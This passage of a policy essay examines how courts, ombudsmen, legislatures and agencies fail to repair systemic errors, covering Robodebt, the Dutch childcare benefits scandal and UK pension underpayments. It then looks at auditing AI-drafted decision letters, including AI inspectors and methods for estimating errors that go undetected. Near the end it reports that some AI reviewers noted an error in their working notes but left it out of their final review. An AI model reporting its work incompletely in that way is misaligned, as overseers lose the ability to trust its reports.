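The 2007 model also suggests caution about forced disclosure, because agencies in it have nothing to gain by hiding useful work. A court that could see the work would be more willing to uphold the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore favor making disclosure easier or judges more expert over forcing disclosure. An agency that used AI to avoid work has an incentive to hide how little it did, so voluntary disclosure would probably reveal the careful agencies first.

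### What happens after an agency loses

Courts uphold about 70% of the agency decisions that reach them, according to a review of earlier research by Pierce (2011), *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?* That figure combines many kinds of decision and several legal tests. It excludes rules that nobody challenges, including those whose errors nobody noticed.

Courts that rule against an agency often send the decision back without ending the policy. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) followed federal appeals cases that courts had sent back and found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of them. At that rate, if courts rejected about 30 of 100 challenged decisions, challengers would get a major change in about 12.

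*Ossification Revisited* (Jordan 2000) looked only at rules, specifically those that the federal appeals court in Washington had found inadequately explained between 1985 and 1995. Agencies did even better in this study, still managing to carry out their policies in about 80% of cases. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they covered different kinds of decision and an agency can make a major change while keeping its main policy.

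Review can succeed even when the agency keeps its policy. If the pipeline agency finds a sound study showing that three-year inspections are safe, the court has corrected the reasoning and the rule deserves to survive. If no such study exists, the agency may have to abandon the change. The danger is that it will instead ask a model for another plausible justification, and the challengers will have to start again. Losing in court deters an agency less when it can produce a new explanation in minutes instead of months.

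HHS tried much the same policy twice, although nobody has shown that it used AI to do so. In October 2025, Judge Beryl Howell struck down an earlier notice to the teen pregnancy programs, calling its requirements "contrived out of thin air" (Bloomberg Tax, *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions*, 2025). In June 2026, HHS put several of the same requirements into its new conditions, and three days later it canceled nearly all existing grants in the program. The grantees had to sue again. Cooper blocked the new conditions but left the cancellations in place because he was unsure whether his court had the power to reverse them.

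A judge may also leave a faulty rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation. When judges strike a rule down, the decision may soon protect fewer people. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows judges to cancel a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court rules that it does not, a family that wins its case against the pipeline rule might get yearly inspections restored near its house, while the same false premise still justifies fewer inspections elsewhere.

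## Do institutions fix the cause after an alarm?

A ruling that helps only one household is a bigger problem for decisions about benefits and debts than for general rules, because thousands of people can receive letters with the same mistake and each has to complain separately.

After a valid complaint, a responder can correct that case, correct all similar cases, or repair the process that produced them. In the invented example of Ana, the agency could grant her help with rent, search for everyone else whose refusal left out the childcare deduction, or rewrite the prompt so the model stops omitting it. A new prompt protects future applicants but doesn't help people who were already wrongly refused, so a full response includes all three.

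| Responder | The one case | Similar cases | The process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | Can change the decision | Usually has no power over decisions that nobody appealed | Can report a pattern |
| Ombudsman | Can recommend a correction | Can recommend a search | Can recommend a change |
| Legislature | Can press the agency | Can pay for compensation | Can change the law |
| Agency | Can change the decision | Can search its files and correct them | Can change its rules, software or prompts |

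Only the agency can do all three by itself, and it is also the body that made the mistake.

Official inquiries into two large failures, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, have traced what happened to years of complaints. Neither case involved a language model. Robodebt applied a fixed formula. The Dutch tax authority used a conventional risk model to pick some applications for checking, but much of the harm came from a harsh reading of the law and from how officials treated parents.

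### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the average showed $500 in every fortnight. Unless she could explain the difference, the government would demand money back and could add a 10% recovery fee.

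In-house lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). Kyrou is a judge and president of the tribunal that replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people contested their debts. Between 2016 and 2022, members of the old tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The members were objecting to a formula that the department used on everybody, so the 431 decisions were also strong evidence about the debts of people who had not appealed.

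The department appealed none of the 431 decisions but kept averaging. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, asked it to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases. It continued averaging on the basis that some tribunal members still accepted the practice.

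The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level but usually published those at the next level up, so an appeal would have made the dispute public. A May 2018 recommendation opposed challenging one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, later admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

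These alarms passed five of the six steps in the detection chain. People saw the error, proved it and reported it, and the tribunal heard them and corrected their debts. But nobody took the last step, which was to remove the cause.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation failed earlier, at the proof stage, because the Ombudsman depended on the officials under investigation for an honest account of their own legal advice. After heavy public criticism in late 2016, the department paused the scheme and the Ombudsman examined it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, though there was not enough admissible evidence for a criminal case.

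Because of the delay, about four fifths of the scheme's reviews took place after its faults were public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites figures of 220,439 reviews before early 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government then canceled the debts based wholly or partly on averaging and repaid the money, including to people who had never complained.

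### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who made a small mistake in a childcare benefit claim could lose the whole benefit. If a parent received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of the required personal contribution, the tax authority could reclaim the full €10,000. It could also stop payments to every client of a childcare agency it suspected of fraud, without first looking at each parent's case.

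The law did not explicitly require full repayment. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials could reduce a benefit in proportion to the mistake, but that requiring full repayment was also arguable. The tax authority chose to require full repayment. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes a series of warnings that did not change this policy.

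| Date | Alarm | Response | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | A court case over full repayment | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, left full repayment in place | Corrected |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Letters to the social affairs minister from parents and people acting for them | The minister concentrated on a new way to fund childcare | Heard |
| August 2017 | A report by the National Ombudsman on 232 families | Officials apologized to some parents and treated the case as an isolated one | Cause removed |

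The state secretary for finance had wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions, but after the 2012 ruling left one family's debt in place, his officials told him that full repayment was the only legal option. A complaint that fails in court can therefore make an error harder to correct than if nobody had sued. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a later inquiry also severely criticized the Council of State.

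The Ombudsman's report was accurate, and ministers read it, but they drew too narrow a conclusion. In March 2017, a specialist inside the tax authority had already recommended compensating these families. Managers rejected the advice and did not tell the state secretary. In September the ministry told parliament that it had no evidence of unnecessary suffering. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary at the time, later called that answer idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, accepted his officials' view that they had dealt with the matter.

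Snel began to doubt this in March 2019 and promised an audit of similar investigations. Government auditors started work in September, two years after the Ombudsman's report. In October the Council of State reversed its position on full repayment. Forced collection continued in the other cases until parliament insisted on a halt in November. The tax authority had accused 25,000 to 35,000 parents of malice or gross negligence, and a later random check suggested that 94% of these accusations were unjustified.

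#### Correcting everybody, including people who were not harmed

The government then offered compensation very widely. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. Recognized victims received at least €30,000 each, and the total had passed €1.7 billion, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

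In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims (summarized in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Many parents qualified because they said the tax authority had stopped their benefit without writing to them first. Records of those letters existed, but ministers did not let the officials assessing the claims use them. If NRC's sources are right, the government paid at least €600 million to people it had not harmed in this way.

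State Secretary Palmen rejected the account in a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Palmen's main argument is that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that some parents qualified for more than one reason. Officials would have to repeat every assessment to find out who was affected, and Palmen refuses to do this because parents were promised certainty.

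Checking each claim strictly would have repeated the suspicion that caused the scandal, but paying on a parent's word creates errors that go undetected. Reviewers could estimate the number of mistaken payments from a random sample of files, without taking money back from anyone.

Correction can also take years to finish. Some parents lost far more than €30,000, and more than 20,000 parents had applied for further damages by June 2026. The ministry estimated that its original procedure for these claims would have taken another ten to twenty years. It has since opened faster routes and aims to finish by the end of 2027.

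### When complaints lead to a wider search

Michigan's response to its unemployment agency's false fraud findings was slow but much better. The agency rechecked the findings that nobody had appealed and reversed most of them.

Michigan differed from Australia and the Netherlands in several ways. An independent auditor had counted and published the appeal results, whereas the Australian tribunal's rulings stayed private. Michigan's judges had sided with claimants, whereas the highest Dutch court sided with the tax authority for years. The Michigan agency could also list every fraud finding and identify those the computer had made alone. None of this depended on the agency acting voluntarily, because the auditor, politicians and a lawsuit kept up the pressure.

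The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell offers a smaller example. After an opponent warned it about errors in one motion, the firm reviewed its other filings and reported more errors to the court. It had few documents to check, and its reputation would have suffered badly if someone else had found them.

Australia has tried to make such searches routine. Its new tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant legal conclusion, and its president must notify ministers and agencies of systemic issues. They then have three months to tell the Administrative Review Council, which oversees administrative law, what they will do. Kyrou (2026), in *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*, reports two such notices so far. The tribunal completes more than 65,000 cases a year, so he asks all its staff to look for patterns.

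A registry employee spotted the pattern behind the 2025 notice. The tax office was automatically taking families' tax refunds to pay off alleged benefit debts, without checking whether a family already had a repayment plan. The council opened an inquiry in November 2025 and had not finished it by July 2026. There is evidence that the new system can connect similar cases, but not yet that it can get the cause removed.

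The other notice, from 2024, concerned a department that kept using its own interpretation of a law after the tribunal had rejected it. The department appealed, and the High Court eventually agreed with its interpretation. Agencies therefore need a way to contest a ruling they think is wrong. The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position*, published in June 2026, tells them to appeal or ask for a stay instead of ignoring the decision. The department responsible for Robodebt did neither, so no higher body could decide who was right.

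### Why agencies stop at one case

One complaint rarely shows that other people have the same problem. Dutch ministers heard about particular childcare agencies and did not ask how many parents elsewhere were in the same position. When a new minister took over, the handover barely covered the subject. The finance ministry collected the money and the social affairs ministry set the policy, so each could wait for the other to propose a change.

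Conceding individual cases can also save an agency a lot of money. Suppose it has sent 10,000 people an unlawful demand for $2,000 each, and 300 of them appeal. If it concedes all 300 cases, it loses $600,000 and keeps its claim to the other $19.4 million. If it fights one case and loses in a published ruling, it may have to give up the whole $20 million. The fewer people appeal, the more it gains by settling quietly. The official who settles may just want to spare everyone a hearing, but the agency still keeps its claim against the people who didn't appeal.

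Australia's reforms do not entirely prevent this. Kyrou accepts that an agency could still avoid a ruling from the tribunal's senior panel by offering the applicant a favorable settlement. The tribunal's president could still report the problem to ministers, which would at least keep it from being forgotten once the case settled.

Admitting a general error has larger consequences for an institution than refunding one person. Dutch officials feared the precedent they would set by compensating the few hundred families in the Ombudsman's report. The Dutch committee found that the immediate expense was not an obstacle. The tax authority had also received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Admitting that many refusals were wrong would have weakened the case for that budget.

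Staff shortages make all this worse, because people with a backlog look for ways to close files. In February 2016 there was an official proposal at the Dutch tax authority to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans by treating every parent who owed more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent, without checking. The committee could not establish what happened to the proposal. Prendergast's reason for leaving some valid complaints uninvestigated was to keep officials from becoming too afraid to refuse anyone, which is unlike any of these motives.

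### Does AI drafting make repair easier?

An agency that finds a faulty instruction in a prompt can change it in minutes, without retraining hundreds of staff. But Robodebt also had a single central cause, and the government left it in place for years. The reasons agencies correct only the case that raised the alarm apply just as much to AI-drafted letters.

Affected cases may be harder to find when a language model drafts the letters. Robodebt used the same formula for everybody, so the department could identify the debts that relied on it. A language model may leave out the childcare deduction in one letter out of 50 and word each refusal differently, so no database entry marks the faulty letters.

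Another model could help find the faulty letters. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 letters omit the deduction, and a model that compares every letter with the claimant's file flags 95% of the faulty letters and 1% of the sound ones. Staff would then have 2,880 letters to read, 1,900 of them faulty. At ten minutes each, that would take 480 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours to reread all 100,000. If the agency has also kept its prompts, staff can see when someone added the faulty instruction and search only the letters written after that date.

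Institutions cannot search for other documents with the same problem without records, and some agencies, such as the US Department of Transportation, normally delete theirs within days. At West Midlands Police, people who knew that Copilot had supplied the fictitious football match did not tell the chief constable. A force that doesn't know who used the tool can correct one report, but it cannot look for others like it.

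Suppliers also replace their models. If the agency switches to a new version before anyone investigates a complaint, the same prompt may produce a correct letter. Staff may then decide that the problem is fixed, although the old refusals are still in force, or blame the official who signed the letter. An agency can largely avoid these mistakes by recording which version wrote each document and keeping access to that version. It should also test any new prompt on old cases, including ones the previous prompt got right, because an instruction that fixes the childcare deduction could cause errors elsewhere.

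It may still be unclear who has to make the repair. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a person who reviews a system's output sees only the results of others' earlier choices about its goals and data. He separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political failures to decide how to weigh fairness against efficiency. His argument concerns systems that adjust themselves and act continuously, so it applies only partly to a tool that drafts letters from a fixed prompt. But even with such a tool, Ana's refusal could be the fault of the official, the prompt's writer, the model's supplier or the minister who set the policy, and each would need to change something different.

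Conventional software already causes such disputes. In the Australian tax refund case, the head of the social services department and the tax commissioner both maintain that taking the refund is not a decision by either of them that the tribunal can review, which would leave a family with no decision to appeal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit them. For a drafting tool, the nearest equivalents would be the prompts, the model version and the test results. An agency that keeps these records and wants to fix an error will probably find it easier to do so with AI than with hundreds of human drafters, but an agency can also avoid learning about errors by keeping no records.

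### Who can force a repair in the United States?

The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence* describes how US agencies sometimes decline to follow an appeals court's ruling in later cases. An agency may do this when a different appeals court will review its next decision, which can let a second court consider the question. Critics object most when the agency rejects the rulings of the same court that will review its decision. A claimant can then win only by going to court, which most people never do.

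Inspectors general are better placed to look beyond one case. They are auditors inside federal agencies who also report to Congress, and they can examine files whether or not anyone has complained. The agriculture department's inspector general, for example, showed that states were arguing away errors in food assistance. Inspectors general can recommend fixes but cannot order them.

Inspectors general are in a weaker position than they were. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that he had broken the law, which requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. Their offices still do audits, but an inspector general now has more reason to hesitate before investigating an AI project that the White House favors.

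Congress can change the law, withhold money and question officials in public. Senator Grassley's inquiry established within months that staff had used AI to draft two federal judges' faulty orders. Outsiders have done more than Congress to expose AI use in federal agencies, through journalism, records requests and lawsuits. Congress can follow up on these discoveries, but it needs accurate answers from the agencies. The Dutch committee found that ministers had repeatedly given parliament incomplete, inaccurate or late information about the childcare benefit.

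A legislature may also have helped to cause the error. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher action against fraud. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a clause allowing exceptions for extreme hardship, although the Council of State's advisers had recommended one in 2004. Members of Congress who want faster deregulation may be slow to investigate the tools agencies use to achieve it.

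## How can complaints and inspection be combined?

Complaints and inspection turn up very different errors, and an agency cannot fix the cause of an error it never hears about. Hospitals have measured this difference better than benefits agencies have. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared a review of 5,375 patient records at 14 Dutch hospitals with the complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports the hospitals had received. Doctors who read the records found 498 adverse events, which are injuries caused by a patient's care rather than the illness. Only 18 of these (3.6%) also appeared in a complaint, claim or staff report.

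Patients also notice things that hospital staff do not report. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) found that at another Dutch hospital, rude or inconsiderate treatment made up 22% of the problems in patients' complaints but 0.3% of those in staff reports. Doctors seldom record their own rudeness in patients' files, so reading more files would reveal little of it.

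Benefits files have similar gaps. If Ana, the cleaner in the invented example, lost one of her jobs last week, an auditor can't learn that from her file. An agency that keeps the right records can combine complaints and inspection so that each covers what the other misses.

| Gap | How to cover it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody complains about a benefit wrongly granted | Auditors sample awards as well as refusals | The complete case file |
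| The file lacks a fact that only the applicant knows | Auditors phone the applicants in their sample, and the agency makes complaining easy | The evidence the agency had when it decided |
| A complaint reveals one instance of a repeated mistake | Staff search for the others | The prompt, drafts and model version behind each letter |

Auditors who phoned applicants would also learn how many had noticed an error but not complained. An auditor could ask Ana whether she earned $1,980 in March, and she could correct the figure without filing an appeal.

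### Searching for the same error elsewhere

DWP, the British benefits department, calls its formal procedure for complaint-triggered searches a Legal Entitlements and Administrative Practices (LEAP) exercise. In early 2020, after press reports that DWP had underpaid some women's state pensions, more women contacted it to check their own. DWP confirmed a significant problem that August and began reviewing all at-risk cases in January 2021. DWP estimated that it may have underpaid around 134,000 pensioners, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayments of State Pension* (2021). It reviewed cases individually to learn why the underpayments had happened as well as how much it owed.

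An earlier search started much too late. From 2011, DWP paid some disabled people only one part of Employment and Support Allowance when they may have qualified for another part too. Staff spotted a number of cases but did not realize the problem was wider. In 2016, after two tribunal cases, the department's fraud and error team finally alerted senior managers, who ordered a search, according to Civil Service World's *DWP redeploys 400 civil servants to check benefit claims amid widespread underpayments*.

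That search also missed people. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *An investigation into DWP’s handling of migration to Employment and Support Allowance* concerns one of them, Ms U, to whom DWP owed arrears of £19,832.55. The Ombudsman asked DWP to help everyone else the search had missed. DWP refused, saying there was no evidence of others in her position. The Ombudsman answered that if DWP had treated others as it treated Ms U, they would have had little chance to supply such evidence, because DWP would have told them they could not complain to its independent examiner and would not have mentioned the Ombudsman.

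A search can also be too broad. Disability Rights UK reports that by January 2021 DWP had examined nearly 900,000 disability cases in another exercise but had made back-payments in only 3,700 of them, or 0.4%. DWP had predicted a share 35 times as high. Either few people were affected, or the reviewers failed to recognize those who were. Different reviewers could find out which by rechecking a random sample of the cases DWP closed without payment.

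Random sampling can also help an agency decide when to stop searching. Suppose a complaint about a missing childcare deduction leads an agency to check 5,000 of its 100,000 letters. It then randomly samples 300 of the other 95,000 and finds no further cases. That result makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, but a 1% rate would still mean 950 letters with the error. The agency might reasonably extend the search to letters from the same month or the same version of the prompt.

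### Records that let someone repeat the work

Mathew McCubbins helped to introduce the terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" in 1984. His son Colin, a privacy engineer at Google, argues in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* that neither method works well on algorithms. Patrols need expensive experts, and even they often can't explain why a complex model gave a particular answer. A complaint may then lead only to a decision to keep or scrap the system, without anyone learning how to improve it. Rewards and punishments have no effect on software, and the people who built it may not understand its decisions either.

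He proposes to control the computing environment in which agencies run their models. A central agency would approve the software components and record every version. It would also store a copy of the data behind each run so that investigators could repeat it. A program called the "policy runner" would stop any job that broke a written rule. In Ana's case, a rule could block every refusal letter that did not state how much the agency had deducted for childcare.

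McCubbins admits this would be slow and expensive to build. The central agency would have to compete with private companies for engineers, and officials would disagree about how to turn policy into code. He had predictive models in mind, which usually give the same output for the same input. A language model's output varies even when the input is the same. An agency would therefore need to keep the original letter and run the prompt many times on the same version of the model to learn how often an error occurs.

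An agency could adopt the most useful parts without building the whole system. If it stored the prompt, the evidence, the model version, the first draft and the official's changes for each letter, it could investigate most complaints. It should keep these records at least until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed, which is much longer than the Department of Transportation's seven days.

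### Estimating what both methods miss

An agency can use the overlap between the errors found through complaints and those found by an audit to estimate roughly how many both missed, just as it could with two reviewers. Suppose auditors examine 2,000 decisions and find 40 errors. Complaints about the same decisions reveal 30 errors, of which the auditors also found 12.

The auditors therefore found 12 of the 30 errors that complaints revealed, or 40%. If their 40 errors are also 40% of the total, the total is 100:

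30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100.

Complaints and the audit together turned up 58 different errors (30 + 40 − 12), which leaves about 42 undetected. The estimated error rate is 5%, compared with 2% from the audit alone and 1.5% from complaints alone.

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula in the 1970s for two proofreaders reading the same text. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that it becomes reliable when there are many errors and the two readers find them independently. With only 12 shared errors, chance still greatly affects the estimate. An overlap of 15 would have given an estimate of 80, and an overlap of 9 would have given 133.

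The agency should wait until the deadline for complaints has passed, then count only those that turned out to be right. Auditors must not know which decisions drew complaints, because they would look harder at those files. That would increase the overlap between complaints and audit findings and make the estimate too low.

The estimate is also too low when both methods tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose the 2,000 decisions contain 140 errors, 40 that are easy to see and 100 that are hard.

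| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Revealed by complaints | 20 (50%) | 10 (10%) | 30 |
| Found by auditors | 20 (50%) | 20 (20%) | 40 |
| Found by both | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The agency sees the same counts as before (30, 40 and 12) and again estimates 100 errors in total. But the two methods together have missed 82 errors, almost twice as many as the agency thinks. Most of the errors in complaints were easy to find, so the auditors' success with them made the auditors look better than they were.

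Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that assuming all misprints are equally easy to find can be extremely misleading. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the part of a population that has a reasonable chance of being detected. By that standard, the agency should describe its 100 as an estimate of the errors that complainants or auditors could plausibly find. The estimate does not cover false reasons that are visible only in the prompt.

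The formula can still work when complaints miss a whole category of error. Suppose there are 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong awards. Complaints reveal 30 of the refusals and none of the awards, while auditors find 20 of each. If the auditors find 12 of the 30 refusals that drew complaints, the estimate is again 100, which is correct because the auditors are equally good at finding both kinds of error. If they found 10 wrong refusals and 30 wrong awards instead, the expected overlap would be 6, and the estimate would be 200, twice the true number.

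The formula gives no answer when the overlap is zero. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* describes a study in which five ways of detecting harm to patients found no events in common. Adding detectors can help if their findings overlap. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a study of software development, gives four inspectors as the minimum for useful estimates.

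### More sampling or more help?

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 40,000 refusals and 60,000 awards, and has $300,000 to spend on finding errors. It could audit 2,000 randomly chosen files at $150 each, or pay advisers to help 1,500 refused applicants at $200 each, including the cost of the extra hearings.

Assume that auditors recognize half of the errors they see. Among the people who ask for help, 20% have a wrong refusal, and half of those win because of the help.

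| Errors among the 100,000 decisions | 2,000 more audits | Help for 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 unrelated wrong refusals | Auditors find 40 | 150 people win |
| 2,000 unrelated wrong awards | Auditors find 20 | No effect |
| 800 refusals that omit the childcare deduction | About 16 are in the sample | Advisers see about 30 |
| 600 awards that pay a supplement twice | About 12 are in the sample | Advisers see none |

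Help is much better than audits at correcting unrelated wrong refusals, and would do as well even if it changed the result for only 40 of the 1,500 people. Either method should reveal the missing deduction, and the agency could then search for the rest of the 800. Audits are better for wrong awards, whether unrelated or repeated, because people who received too much have no reason to see an adviser.

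Splitting the money may be best. With $60,000 for 400 audits and $240,000 for advice, the agency could help 1,200 people, and 120 of them would win their appeals. The smaller audit would have about a 70% chance of revealing the double payment if auditors recognize it half the time. The agency would give up 30 successful appeals for a good chance of finding an error that affects 600 awards.

The cost of help could rise sharply if more people complain. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in requests to government. For example, some German social courts attributed much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. These attributions are uncertain, and only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT. If hearings did become so slow that helping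 one person cost $600, the budget would cover 500 people and produce 50 successful appeals, only slightly more than the 40 wrong refusals that auditors would find.

Governments can quickly slow a surge in complaints by charging fees, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees often make services harder to reach for people who need them. Fees would also make the estimate of missed errors less reliable, because complaints would come mainly from people who could pay.

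### Proof that review works, and a limit on output

Agencies often cite the official who approves each draft as a safeguard. Green would require them to show that this review works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm, then test whether people can oversee it. The tests could start with ordinary volunteers in a laboratory and then move to the officials who would do the job. The agency would publish its case for the public or an elected body to approve, and would keep monitoring the officials afterwards.

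For Ana's agency, this could mean giving officials a mix of sound and faulty letters with the complete files. If they approved most of the faulty ones, the agency could not present their approval as a safeguard. It could try having officials make a provisional decision before seeing the draft, which Green considers promising. He is more skeptical of training, because studies have found that it reduces people's excessive trust in automated advice but does not eliminate it.

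A reasonable objection is that human drafters have never had to pass such a test. If officials working alone make more mistakes than officials working with AI, a long approval process would keep the worse system in place longer. Models also change before most public consultations finish, so the evidence could be out of date when approval arrives. An agency could reduce both problems by testing officials with and without AI on the same old cases, and repeating the test whenever it changes models.

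Jordan Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that staff's capacity to review drafts should limit how much agencies use language models. Suppose 20 officials each spend six hours a day reviewing letters, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. They can review 240 letters a day. If a model drafts 2,000 a day and the officials must review them all, they have less than four minutes for each.

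Ascher would also match the amount of review to the harm a mistake could do, and avoid AI where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. For summaries of public comments, he suggests testing a model on old rulemakings or checking its output against a sample of comments that staff already consider significant. Staff could also put the same question to a model more than once, since different answers suggest it may be unreliable.

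A limit on output delays decisions, and a claimant who waits six months for a correct letter may lose her home in the meantime. To save time, an agency could review every refusal but only a random sample of awards, which would still measure the errors nobody reports. But no limit can guarantee that officials use their 30 minutes well, and Ascher accepts that they may still approve drafts without thinking.

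### The dispute over "scrutability theater"

Agencies could keep excellent records of reasoning that had little to do with their decisions. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued that AI could make bureaucracy easier to scrutinize. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) replied that this assumes the reasons an agency gives are the ones it used. In his view, agencies make most decisions before the formal process begins, and AI may simply make their justifications look better.

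In a note published with the reply, Caputo calls this danger "scrutability theater". He agrees that agencies need better incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly.

Caputo's answer is convincing for errors that a reader can check against public evidence, such as a wrong price in a cost estimate. It is less convincing when the stated reason is not the real one, because an outside model would need the officials' prompts or emails to discover the motive.

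Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. In the pipeline example, an inspector could compare the number of leaks the agency predicted with the number that occurred. A fluent preamble would not make the result look better, but the public would have to live with the rule for several years before anyone could make the comparison.

### Inspection by another AI system

An independent AI inspector could read every letter, which would be impractical for any team of auditors. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have published results from a pilot that combined such inspection with complaints about AI-drafted decisions. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted errors in scientific papers.

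AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Three of the better systems, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open-weight models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all errors, even in that field. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which used 115 papers with one logical error each, the best system caught 27% of the errors. Some systems recorded an error in their working notes but left it out of the final review, so an agency should keep an AI inspector's notes as well as its verdict.

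An inspector may also miss the same errors as the drafter. In the medical-image experiment described earlier, a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. Starting a new session does not seem to solve this. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models that reviewed a text in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors and 13% of errors that depended on context. They did about as well in the session where they had written the text, finding 50% and 18%.

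A different tool may check a draft better than the tool that wrote it. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with AI, reports that the drafting tool caught almost none of its own false citations and arithmetic mistakes, while a second tool caught nearly all of them. It also calculates that two tools that each catch 55% of errors would together catch 80%, but this holds only if they miss errors independently. If both miss the same 45%, they still catch only 55% together.

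Models from different companies can make the same mistake if they receive the same faulty information. If a scanner copied Ana's $740 payslip twice, both the drafter and the inspector might calculate her earnings as $1,980. An inspector that reads only the drafter's summary of the file can't detect that the caseworker's note is missing. Giving the inspector the original evidence may therefore matter more than using a model from another company.

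The agency's instructions to its inspector can also distort the results. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models that were told how many errors to expect with models that were not. When researchers told GPT-5.4 the correct number, its score for counting errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying them stayed at 0.20. An agency that tells its inspector to expect errors in 2% of letters may get a report of about 2% regardless of the true rate.

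AI can also help people choose which files to read. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their risk of error. Checking the riskiest 20% would catch an estimated 40% of major errors, twice as many as checking a random 20%. Other language models had labeled the translations as right or wrong, so the estimate may omit errors they all missed.

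Complaints are a useful check on an AI inspector because claimants have information from outside the agency's systems. Suppose tribunals uphold 50 complaints about letters that the inspector had already examined, and the inspector had passed 35 of those letters. It would have missed 70% of the errors those claimants proved. Its miss rate for other errors could be higher or lower, but the agency would know not to treat a clean report as proof that its letters were correct.
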